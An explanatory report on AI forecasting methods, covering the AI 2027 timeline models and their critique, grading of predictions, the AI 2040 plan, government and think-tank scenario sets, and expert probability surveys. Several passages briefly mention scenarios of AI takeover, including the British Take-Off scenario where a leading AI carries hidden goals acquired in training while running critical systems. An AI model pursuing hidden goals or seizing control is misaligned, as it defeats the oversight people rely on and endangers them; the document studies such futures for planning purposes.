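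One version of the first part relies on time horizons, a measure from the testing organisation METR. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The forecaster estimates how fast this horizon will grow and how long it must become for AI to do all the coding. Lifland chose a threshold of 10 years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.

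### Does the mathematics add anything?

The computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code for the first part of the model. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes that takes 4.5 months to double. The authors gave roughly equal weight to two main possibilities, one in which the doubling time stays constant and a "superexponential" one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the superexponential case:

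time for n doublings = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

The total stays below 45 months however large n is. The table uses this formula and assumes 2,000 working hours a year. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI's help with AI research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Time at a constant doubling time | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
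| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that could only do tasks that take humans 15 billionths of a second would be doing ten-year projects within four years. When a Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The shape of the curve therefore matters much more than what AI can do at the start. titotal complains that the authors chose the 10% without explaining it or allowing for any uncertainty about it.

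Lifland's main argument for the curve is that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must become infinite. He also thinks that someone who can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires many. Titotal doubts this, arguing that an amateur with good tutorials might manage a week-long coding job but a year-long one takes experience, and that AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

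Even if Lifland is right that the horizon must become infinite, his argument doesn't show when that will happen. Filan asked him why it should happen in 2027 and not 2053. Lifland replied that the curve's shape is hard to set, and that this is one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with disagreement about how long a horizon is enough.

The authors corrected several mistakes that titotal had found and paid a $500 reward. They still defended the model as the least bad one available, and said it gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 even without the superexponential curve. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views of how closely a model should match past data, and considers titotal too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* describes running the code with the superexponential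 curve's probability set to about zero, because its writer had already found the curve suspicious. Readers can change an assumption this way only when forecasters publish a model rather than just a date.

The modelling appears to have changed its authors' forecasts, although some readers concluded that they had chosen numbers to match their intuitions and might as well have drawn the curve by hand. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025, mainly because of another version of the model. Lifland moved his from 2035 to 2032 and then 2031 as the work progressed. He moved it to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. These changes don't show that the modelling made their forecasts more accurate.

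They have since reduced their reliance on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace a company's programmers. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

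This method is less sensitive to the shape of the curve, but it needs a good estimate of the current uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and using it would delay the date by about two years. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. The authors suspect that Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

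### The likeliest year and the median date

When *AI 2027* came out, none of its authors had a median date (the date by which they gave even odds) as early as 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the story began but had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he considered most likely, and because, as Alexander admits, changing it would have been annoying.

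The invented probabilities in this table show how the two can differ.

| Arrival of AGI | Probability | Probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| 2031–2040 | 28% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode of the forecast for AGI's arrival is 2027, but the median is early 2030. The median is later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a few years before it. Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it is faster than about 80% of the possibilities. This roughly fits the table, in which AGI has a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

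Someone with these beliefs could publish "2027" one day and "2030" the next without having changed their mind. In December 2025, the authors released a new model whose output was closer to a median. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers compared this output with the old mode, and some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. In the comments on that post, one of the authors says they wrote to each publication but only one replied, and it denied having made a mistake.

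The newspapers were right that the dates had slipped. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. The authors concede that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Using the mode in the title probably added to the confusion.

### One path or many possibilities

Kokotajlo thinks that writing a detailed story reveals gaps in the writer's thinking. While working on an earlier, private scenario, he realised that AI companies that fell behind would have a new reason to call for safety rules. A story with dates can also be checked against events. If two people each write one, they can find where their expectations diverge and later see who was right. Lifland adds that a story makes the subject feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument does.

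In January 2025, before *AI 2027* appeared, participants in an online forum discussed whether writing a single detailed story is a sensible way to think about the future. One saw the future as a cloud of possibilities that becomes harder to map further ahead, and worried that writing out a single path would give a false impression of confidence. Another replied that people often reason better about a specific story. This participant couldn't see how power could pass quickly from people to AI without a forcible takeover, and wanted the sceptic to describe how that might happen. Kokotajlo said that he too saw a wide range of possibilities but loved writing scenarios anyway.

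They all agreed that the future was very uncertain, but they disagreed about the effect of writing out one path. The lie detectors and the missing good ending show that Kokotajlo and his coauthors learned something by writing *AI 2027*. The danger is greater for readers, since vivid detail tends to make a story seem more probable. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of events unfolding exactly as written was extremely small. If the story's timing had a 20% chance of being right, its account of AI's goals had a 15% chance, and the two were unrelated, the chance of both being right would be about 3%, before counting any other detail.

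He hoped other people would write alternative branches, so that readers would see a tree of possible futures. A contest for new scenarios attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor, but governments and think tanks have since published sets of AI scenarios.

Critics also found the story too smooth. Lifland gives the example of an extreme event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave such events out, but the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. A story built from the most likely step each month is therefore unlikely as a whole. Lifland thinks he and his colleagues should probably have included more extreme events, though each one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

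The omission also affects the dates. One reviewer, who expected people to lose control of AI in about 2028, compared the method to planning a building project by imagining each step going normally. This mistake, known as the planning fallacy, leads people to underestimate how long projects take. War over Taiwan, tariffs on computer chips or strict regulation could delay AI by years, and the reviewer doubted that any lucky breakthrough could save as much time. This is a good reason to expect the median date to be later than the story's, as the authors did.

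Kokotajlo takes more seriously the criticism that a story about a race with China could encourage one. He also worries that AI companies will use *AI 2027* to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety. He answers that the companies would have found other excuses, and that people need to know about a danger to avoid it.

### Checking the story against events

In February 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the results as a pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that events kept up with the story, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

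pace = time taken in the story to reach a level ÷ time taken in reality

OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and $500 billion that October. In the story, the $500 billion valuation comes in June. About two months of progress in the story therefore took six months in reality, which is roughly 0.33 times the story's pace.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
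|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors put the pace at about 65%, but this depends heavily on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computation, which mostly grew as predicted. If those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged only 53%, given the overall mean of 75%. The authors preferred to weight by category because they consider computation less important than what AI can do with it.

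The measured pace of progress also depends on which projection it is compared with. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, AI agents that could order food or fill in spreadsheets appeared and struggled to find many users. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors admit that their description of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Others were vague, like some of Kahn and Wiener's innovations. One reader gave the claim that companies would update their models "frequently" a B or B-minus, and complained that the authors never defined the word.

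The authors also used the pace to adjust the story's dates. In the story, the rapid rise to superintelligence lasts from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Using 0.84, the median of the individual predictions, would move the end to mid-2028, about a year earlier. The authors' own estimate was later, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow.

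In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and put real progress at 70–90% of the story's pace, with about 75% as its working figure. Some of the rise since the previous grading may come from a change in the list of predictions. The project removed the mid-2025 predictions of coding scores, which had been among the least accurate, but it also removed the late-2025 predictions about computation, which had mostly done well. It was pleased with the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", but judged the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", less accurate because it saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects. The largest numerical error was to predict much more public concern about AI than a survey had found. By early October the project had published no later grading.

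The authors choose what to grade, how to weight it and how to interpret unclear results. They don't seem to have used this freedom to improve their score, since in February they could have reported 84% instead of 65%. A survey analysed by Epoch AI, in collaboration with the AI Futures Project, offers a partial comparison, with 421 people making separate predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast was also too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, against an actual 81%) and for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem (2%, against about 0.6%), so these errors were not unique to forecasts written as stories. The survey's forecasters did well on several other tests but expected the combined revenue of three AI companies to be $16 billion, about half the actual figure. *AI 2027* came much closer on revenue, though it made the prediction for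 only one company.

Neither grading tests the most important claims. The predictions for 2025 and early 2026 mostly extend existing trends, while the explosive progress, the AI takeover and the deaths all come later. Adjusting every date by the same pace assumes that events will unfold as the story describes, only at a different speed. If AI research runs into a bottleneck in 2027, forecasters won't have been able to predict it from a pace of 75% up to then.

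Kokotajlo is nevertheless encouraged that the grading gives roughly the same date for automated coding as the three methods in the August update. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. He says he guessed them without working out the results first, but the authors acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

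Later forecasts will be harder to grade. In August the authors clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. If governments do intervene, a missed date won't show that the authors were wrong.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which governments do intervene. Like *AI 2027*, *AI 2040: Plan A* has a year-by-year narrative and more than a dozen supplements, but it is meant as a recommendation. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, calls it "a wish list, a positive vision, a road map". The story begins in a world much like the one in *AI 2027*, except that the United States makes only good decisions. Every other country acts in its own interests and tries to thwart the United States when that serves those interests.

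In the story, the United States and China agree to jointly control the supply of AI chips and move existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. They let AI improve at a rate they both accept, then pause in the mid-2030s when it reaches the level of the most brilliant people. For several years they use this AI to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. By about 2040 they trust it enough to give it control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

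The plan still relies on forecasts. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a country would need more than a decade to build a dangerous superintelligence with the hidden 1.5%. This is one reason the pause can't last indefinitely. The plan also depends on China accepting the agreement, which the authors think is plausible because China is behind and would welcome an enforced tie. Critics can dispute any of these claims, and the plan fails if China refuses.

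The plan describes a desirable future and a way to reach it, much as French planners did in the 1950s. It doesn't predict that the United States will follow it, so a failure to do so wouldn't refute it. Alexander says the plan is meant to be a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal leads anywhere better. To judge the plan properly, voters would also need to know what happens if the United States makes some bad decisions along the way, but the story includes none.

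## Government and think-tank scenario sets for AI

*AI 2027* follows one path in detail, but governments and think tanks have more often described several contrasting futures for AI, usually without saying how likely each one is. In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* so that departments could plan from a shared baseline. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have produced similar sets. The main difficulty is choosing a few scenarios from the huge number of possible ones.

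### The five British scenarios

The Office builds its scenarios from six critical uncertainties and scores each from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty | What a 5 means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | Many companies and countries compete, and everyone can afford the best systems | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
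| Security | AI acts as intended, and malicious use is rarer and less severe | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | AI is in use throughout the economy, with a lot of autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | Countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcome that the Office considers plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI that is well beyond 2026 systems and writes nearly all computer code, but can't match skilled people at open-ended work.

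AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. In Slow Burn, public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems limit its use, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are almost as good as the best private ones. Businesses get cheap AI, but so do criminals and hostile states, and attacks generally outpace defences.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also assume equally capable AI, which can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still check and direct the work, unemployment stays stable and wages rise. In Transformation Economy, companies automate whole jobs, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Businesses use more AI than in Augmented Growth, yet the economy does worse because unemployed people spend less and much of the profit goes abroad. A department that planned only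 for how capable AI becomes would miss this difference.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029. The United States controls the best systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety. The leading AI acquired hidden goals during training and already runs critical systems.

None of the scenarios includes any action by the British government. This lets departments add a policy and ask how it would work in each scenario, but it also means the scenarios don't describe what the Office expects to happen.

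### From 32 combinations to five

The Office developed the method for an earlier set, which it wrote in 2023 and published in 2025. With help from more than 70 experts, it chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It checked each outcome against all the others and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Because they did not vote on likelihood, readers can infer little about a scenario's probability from its inclusion in the set.

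The Office notes that the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It kept most of the framework but made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, since companies can use a lot of AI without dismissing many people. Six uncertainties with two extremes each give 64 combinations, and using all five scores for each gives 15,625.

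| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI remains useful even if progress slows |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | New, to balance risks with opportunities |

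As a result, no scenario combines the most capable AI with good security. The Office reasons that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and lag further when progress is fast. But AI that reliably obeyed its owners could still put millions of people out of work and give one country enormous power. A department that tested its plans only against these five scenarios wouldn't consider that case. The Office itself points out that the scenarios also leave out very capable AI that few people adopt, perhaps because of the law or distrust.

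The Office says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each or move from one to another. Slow Burn, for example, could end in a sudden breakthrough in the 2030s. Some parts do exclude each other, though. AI in 2030 can't both fall short of skilled people at open-ended work and outperform experts at almost everything. Whether progress slows, continues or takes off nearly partitions the possible futures, but the full stories don't, since the same cyberattack or election hoax could happen in several of them.

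### How many combinations survive

Morphological analysis lists every combination of factor values and removes the contradictory ones. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. *Morphological Analysis* puts the typical number at between 50,000 and 5 million, far too many to inspect by hand.

Analysts get around this by checking pairs of values. If "companies have stopped releasing their models" contradicts "anyone can download the best models", every combination that contains both can go. Ritchey (2015) gives the number of checks. If factor i has vᵢ values, then:

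number of checks = sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every pair of factors i and j

Five factors with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 values have 768 combinations, but checking every pair of values from different factors takes only 144 checks. Ten factors with five values each have nearly 10 million combinations. They form 45 pairs of factors with 25 checks each, so 1,125 checks are enough to screen all the combinations. Each pair of values that fails rules out 390,625 of them.

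The result depends heavily on how strict the analysts are. A combination of ten values contains 45 pairs and survives only if all 45 pass. If failing pairs are scattered at random, the expected number of surviving combinations is 5¹⁰ × (1 − share of pairs that fail)⁴⁵.

| Share of pairs that fail | Combinations that survive |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 85,000 |
| 20% | About 425 |
| 30% | About 1 |

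Real contradictions tend to cluster around a few factors, which would leave more combinations after the check. Even so, two careful teams could start with the same factors and end up with very different numbers of scenarios. Checking factors in pairs also misses contradictions that involve three or more factors, as does cross-impact analysis.

### How CFG and the OECD chose theirs

CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* contains five scenarios with two endings each, based on developments up to April 2025. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses. The other four are Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

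CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that were relevant to policy and reasonably independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Nine questions have 512 combinations of answers. CFG gives four rules for removing combinations, and applying them would leave 210. It used judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten stories, then revised the stories using comments from outside experts.

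CFG removed some futures because they mattered less to policy, even if they were plausible. One rule excludes worlds where anyone can download powerful models but no large-scale misuse follows, though CFG says it doesn't consider these unlikely. Two other rules remove most of the combinations in which AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research. That speed-up occurs in half of the original 512 combinations but in 80% of the 210 that remain. The 80% is not a sound estimate of the speed-up's probability, because the rules are partly about relevance.

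The rules can also exclude futures by accident. Under one rule, if there is no international agreement and the United States is less than a year ahead of China, no developer can be at least a year ahead of everyone else. Read literally, this also rules out a Chinese developer with a lead of more than a year.

CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. It did include numbers within the scenarios. The computation used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and both rates then decline. Such figures could help readers see which scenario events are following, but not quickly, because the two projections differ by a factor of only 1.4 after one year.

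The OECD's set is simpler. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) describes four scenarios that differ mainly in whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD defines them using its own trial scale of AI capabilities and adds variations to each. The paper offers them as possible trajectories and a baseline for further analysis. According to *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030* (Pathak, 2026), the experts behind the OECD paper had little confidence in their ability to predict.

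The OECD's four speeds would form a partition if they had clear dividing lines, and other researchers have asked experts for the odds of slow, moderate and rapid progress. But sorting scenarios by speed alone puts Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy in the same category, although one is an economic boom and the other brings unemployment as high as in a recession.

The three sets broadly agree on the range of speeds, but they are not independent. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, also advised both CFG and the British government. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* were among CFG's experts, and CFG used the earlier British set to support its choice of method. If this group has overlooked something, it may be missing from all three sets.

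### Letting a computer choose

A computer can do some of the selection. Kilian and colleagues used one to reduce more than 15 million combinations to four scenarios, which they named "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". The computer searched for clusters in experts' forecasts, so the scenarios are unlikely to include a future that no expert thought of.

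Another way to avoid millions of combinations is to study one factor at a time. Convergence Analysis describes how Hua and Belfield did this when they examined whether EU competition law would still work as AI developed. Their factors had 486 combinations, so they considered most factors separately. This approach misses interactions between factors. Someone might prefer AI to arrive late if making it safe is hard, but early if making it safe is easy, and studying arrival dates alone wouldn't reveal that.

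In October 2026 Abdelwahed and colleagues proposed choosing scenarios for their diversity. Their program, Polyscene, starts from an analyst's description of which events are possible, what each actor wants and which outcomes matter. It then looks for one believable story for each different ending it can reach within a set number of events. It doesn't rank the stories by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage.

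The researchers tested Polyscene on wars and shipping, not on AI. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, which makes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible endings. Starting from relations on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, Polyscene produced eight stories in which five pairs went to war. Only three of the 15 pairs had actually gone to war by January 2026, and all three were among those five. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three only about 2% of the time. But the starting data described relations between the countries, and the researchers ran the test after the wars had begun, so it was much easier than a real forecast. The stories about the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

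Polyscene still depends on what the analyst thinks to include. In a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, it would reject the story of the embargo if the analyst had not entered the fact that the oil producers wanted one. Because a scenario is supposed to challenge its readers, Polyscene also leaves out any story that ends as the organisation already expects, which may be the most likely outcome.

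### The case for scenarios in AI policy

Vipul Naik argued in 2014 that most of the effort in thinking about AI's future should go into scenarios, because estimates of when advanced AI would arrive differed too widely to plan around. He cited a 2009 conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within 10 to 100 years, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Naik also observed that scenarios are more common in fields that look further ahead, but conceded that this might partly be because people don't like being proved wrong.

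He still wanted experts to record numerical forecasts for the near future, where they could learn from their mistakes. For longer periods, he suggested writing scenarios 10 to 15 years ahead, then new ones that continue from each of those. Four scenarios at each step would produce 64 after three steps, so somebody would again have to choose among them.

Ten years later, Convergence Analysis could point to evidence that forecasting AI was hard. In a large survey, researchers' answers depended on the wording of the question. In a forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters debated for months and still disagreed about the risk of extinction. Forecasters also had no base rate, because there are no earlier transitions to transformative AI.

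Sarma and colleagues report similar problems in their 2026 review of forecasts of human-level AI for RAND. In a large survey of experts, the median date for machines that can do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. The same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, although such machines might seem to imply it. Changing the wording of a question can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

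These results are good evidence against planning around a single date, but weaker evidence for using scenarios, because scenario writers rely on many of the same experts. If experts can't say when AI will match people, it isn't obvious that they can tell which 13 of 32 futures are plausible. Ruling out a future that contradicts itself does seem to take less foresight than choosing between a 20% and a 40% probability. But the British and CFG teams also removed futures they considered implausible, which is a rough judgement of probability.

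Sarma and colleagues want policymakers to use forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" that help them decide which situations to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also recommend choosing in advance what evidence would change a plan. For example, they say governments should reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far off once AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The British report already mentions early signs that AI can do coding tasks that take people weeks.

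Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. This doesn't invalidate its arguments, but Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, yet they used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Dividing a budget without likelihoods

The main objection to these scenario sets is that a government can't use them to decide how to divide its money. Writing a plan for each of five futures is fairly cheap, but the government may be unable to pay for all five. In an invented example, a minister has £100 million and two programmes that would each use all of it. Retraining is valuable if AI replaces large numbers of workers, while better computer security is equally valuable whether or not it does.

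| Programme | Benefit with mass displacement | Benefit without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | £300 million | £50 million |
| Computer security | £175 million | £175 million |

If p is the probability of mass displacement, retraining has an expected benefit of 50 + 250p million pounds and is the better choice when p is above 50%. As with the city's sea wall, the decision depends on a probability that scenarios don't provide. A cautious minister might choose security because its worst result is better, but someone who thinks p is below 50% would make the same choice.

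When scenarios come without likelihoods, people may treat them as equally likely, as some climate scientists did with emissions scenarios. Two of the five British scenarios, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, involve mass displacement, so this approach gives it a probability of 40% and the minister should choose security. The Department of Health and Social Care's own study used only three of the scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department assumed AI would be highly capable because it wanted to know how the health service should use it. That was sensible for its purpose, but treating those three scenarios as equally likely would give a probability of 67%, and the minister would choose retraining.

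Scenario planners can sometimes choose policies without deciding which scenarios are more likely. The Office advises departments to look for actions that help in several scenarios, and a government can spend a little now and more when warning signs appear. These approaches work until two useful programmes compete for the same money, or until waiting becomes too harmful. Convergence Analysis concedes that few strategies will work in every scenario, and that planners will otherwise have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

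Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They suggest asking conditional questions, such as how AI's progress would vary with investment or diplomatic strategy. In the minister's case, a forecaster would have to estimate how many displaced workers would find jobs with retraining and how many without it.

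The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihood is outside the scope of its work, but some of its findings imply such estimates. It expects a few large companies to continue to dominate the most advanced AI until 2030, whereas many companies and countries compete in the Open Frontier scenario. A reader could conclude that the Office considers Open Frontier less likely than some of the other scenarios and budget less for it, but would have to guess how much less.

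## Slow, moderate or rapid: asking experts for the odds of AI scenarios

The British, CFG and OECD scenario sets do not include probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, wrote three shorter descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and asked experts how likely each was. It first used them in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, and then in a study of how AI might affect the American economy.

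### Three levels of progress

In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It reviews research literature as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. It can write a three-minute song as good as one from a record label. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. Nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories.

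In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or even days, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiates the publishing contracts. Robots can help in any home or factory.

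The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many people use it. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. AI might be ahead of a scenario in coding and behind it in robotics, so respondents choose the scenario that fits best overall.

### The odds

The Forecasting Research Institute introduced LEAP on 10 November 2025, with results from its first three surveys. The panel had more than 300 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute reported that the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, leaving 49% for moderate progress. It later changed how it described these figures.

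In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three levels in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Philip Tetlock, who had led the Good Judgment Project, was one of the researchers. The table shows average probabilities for three of the groups they surveyed.

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
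| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

They also surveyed 27 people at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that these AI experts gave slow progress a 38% chance, almost the same as the economists' estimate.

The economists' answers varied widely around the averages. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability below about 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited. But economists willing to give eight hours to questions about AI may have different views about it from those who weren't, and the weighting can't correct for that.

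### Growth and employment in each scenario

Respondents forecast the American economy under each scenario, then gave an overall forecast that took all the possibilities into account. The table gives the economists' median answers. The 2050 growth figures for slow and moderate progress come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and the participation figure for moderate progress comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

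| Forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Workers' share of national income, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in February 2026. A fall to 55% would be 7 percentage points, but the economists expect a fall of 2.8 points even if progress is slow, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points to AI. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is roughly 11 million workers, which they round to 10 million. They warn that worlds with slow and rapid progress probably differ in other ways too, so AI may not account for the whole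 gap.

The growth forecasts are modest for a world where AI outperforms people at most tasks. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so even in the rapid scenario the economy would grow no faster than it did during the post-war boom. Many of the economists explained that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

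### Adding the scenarios back together

If exactly one scenario will be the best match, the three form a partition. The law of total probability, which a planner can use to turn ranges of emissions into an overall chance of warming, then connects the separate forecasts to the overall one. Expected growth follows the same rule: multiply the expected growth in each scenario by the scenario's probability, then add the results. The economists' figures for 2045–2049 give:

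| Scenario | Probability | Annual growth | Probability × growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.386 | 2.0% | 0.77% |
| Moderate | 0.474 | 2.8% | 1.33% |
| Rapid | 0.140 | 3.5% | 0.49% |
| Total | 1.000 | | 2.59% |

The economists' overall forecast was 2.5%, so the two figures are close. The same calculation gives 2.47% for 2025–2029, compared with an overall forecast of 2.5%, and 57.6% for participation in 2050, compared with 58.3%.

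These small gaps don't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the rule applies to means and the survey's forecasts are medians. Suppose an economist expects growth of exactly 30% with rapid progress and 2% without it, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance. The mean is 5.9%, but the median is still 2%, because there is an 86% chance that growth will be 2%. A median forecast can therefore look ordinary even if the forecaster thinks an enormous boom is possible.

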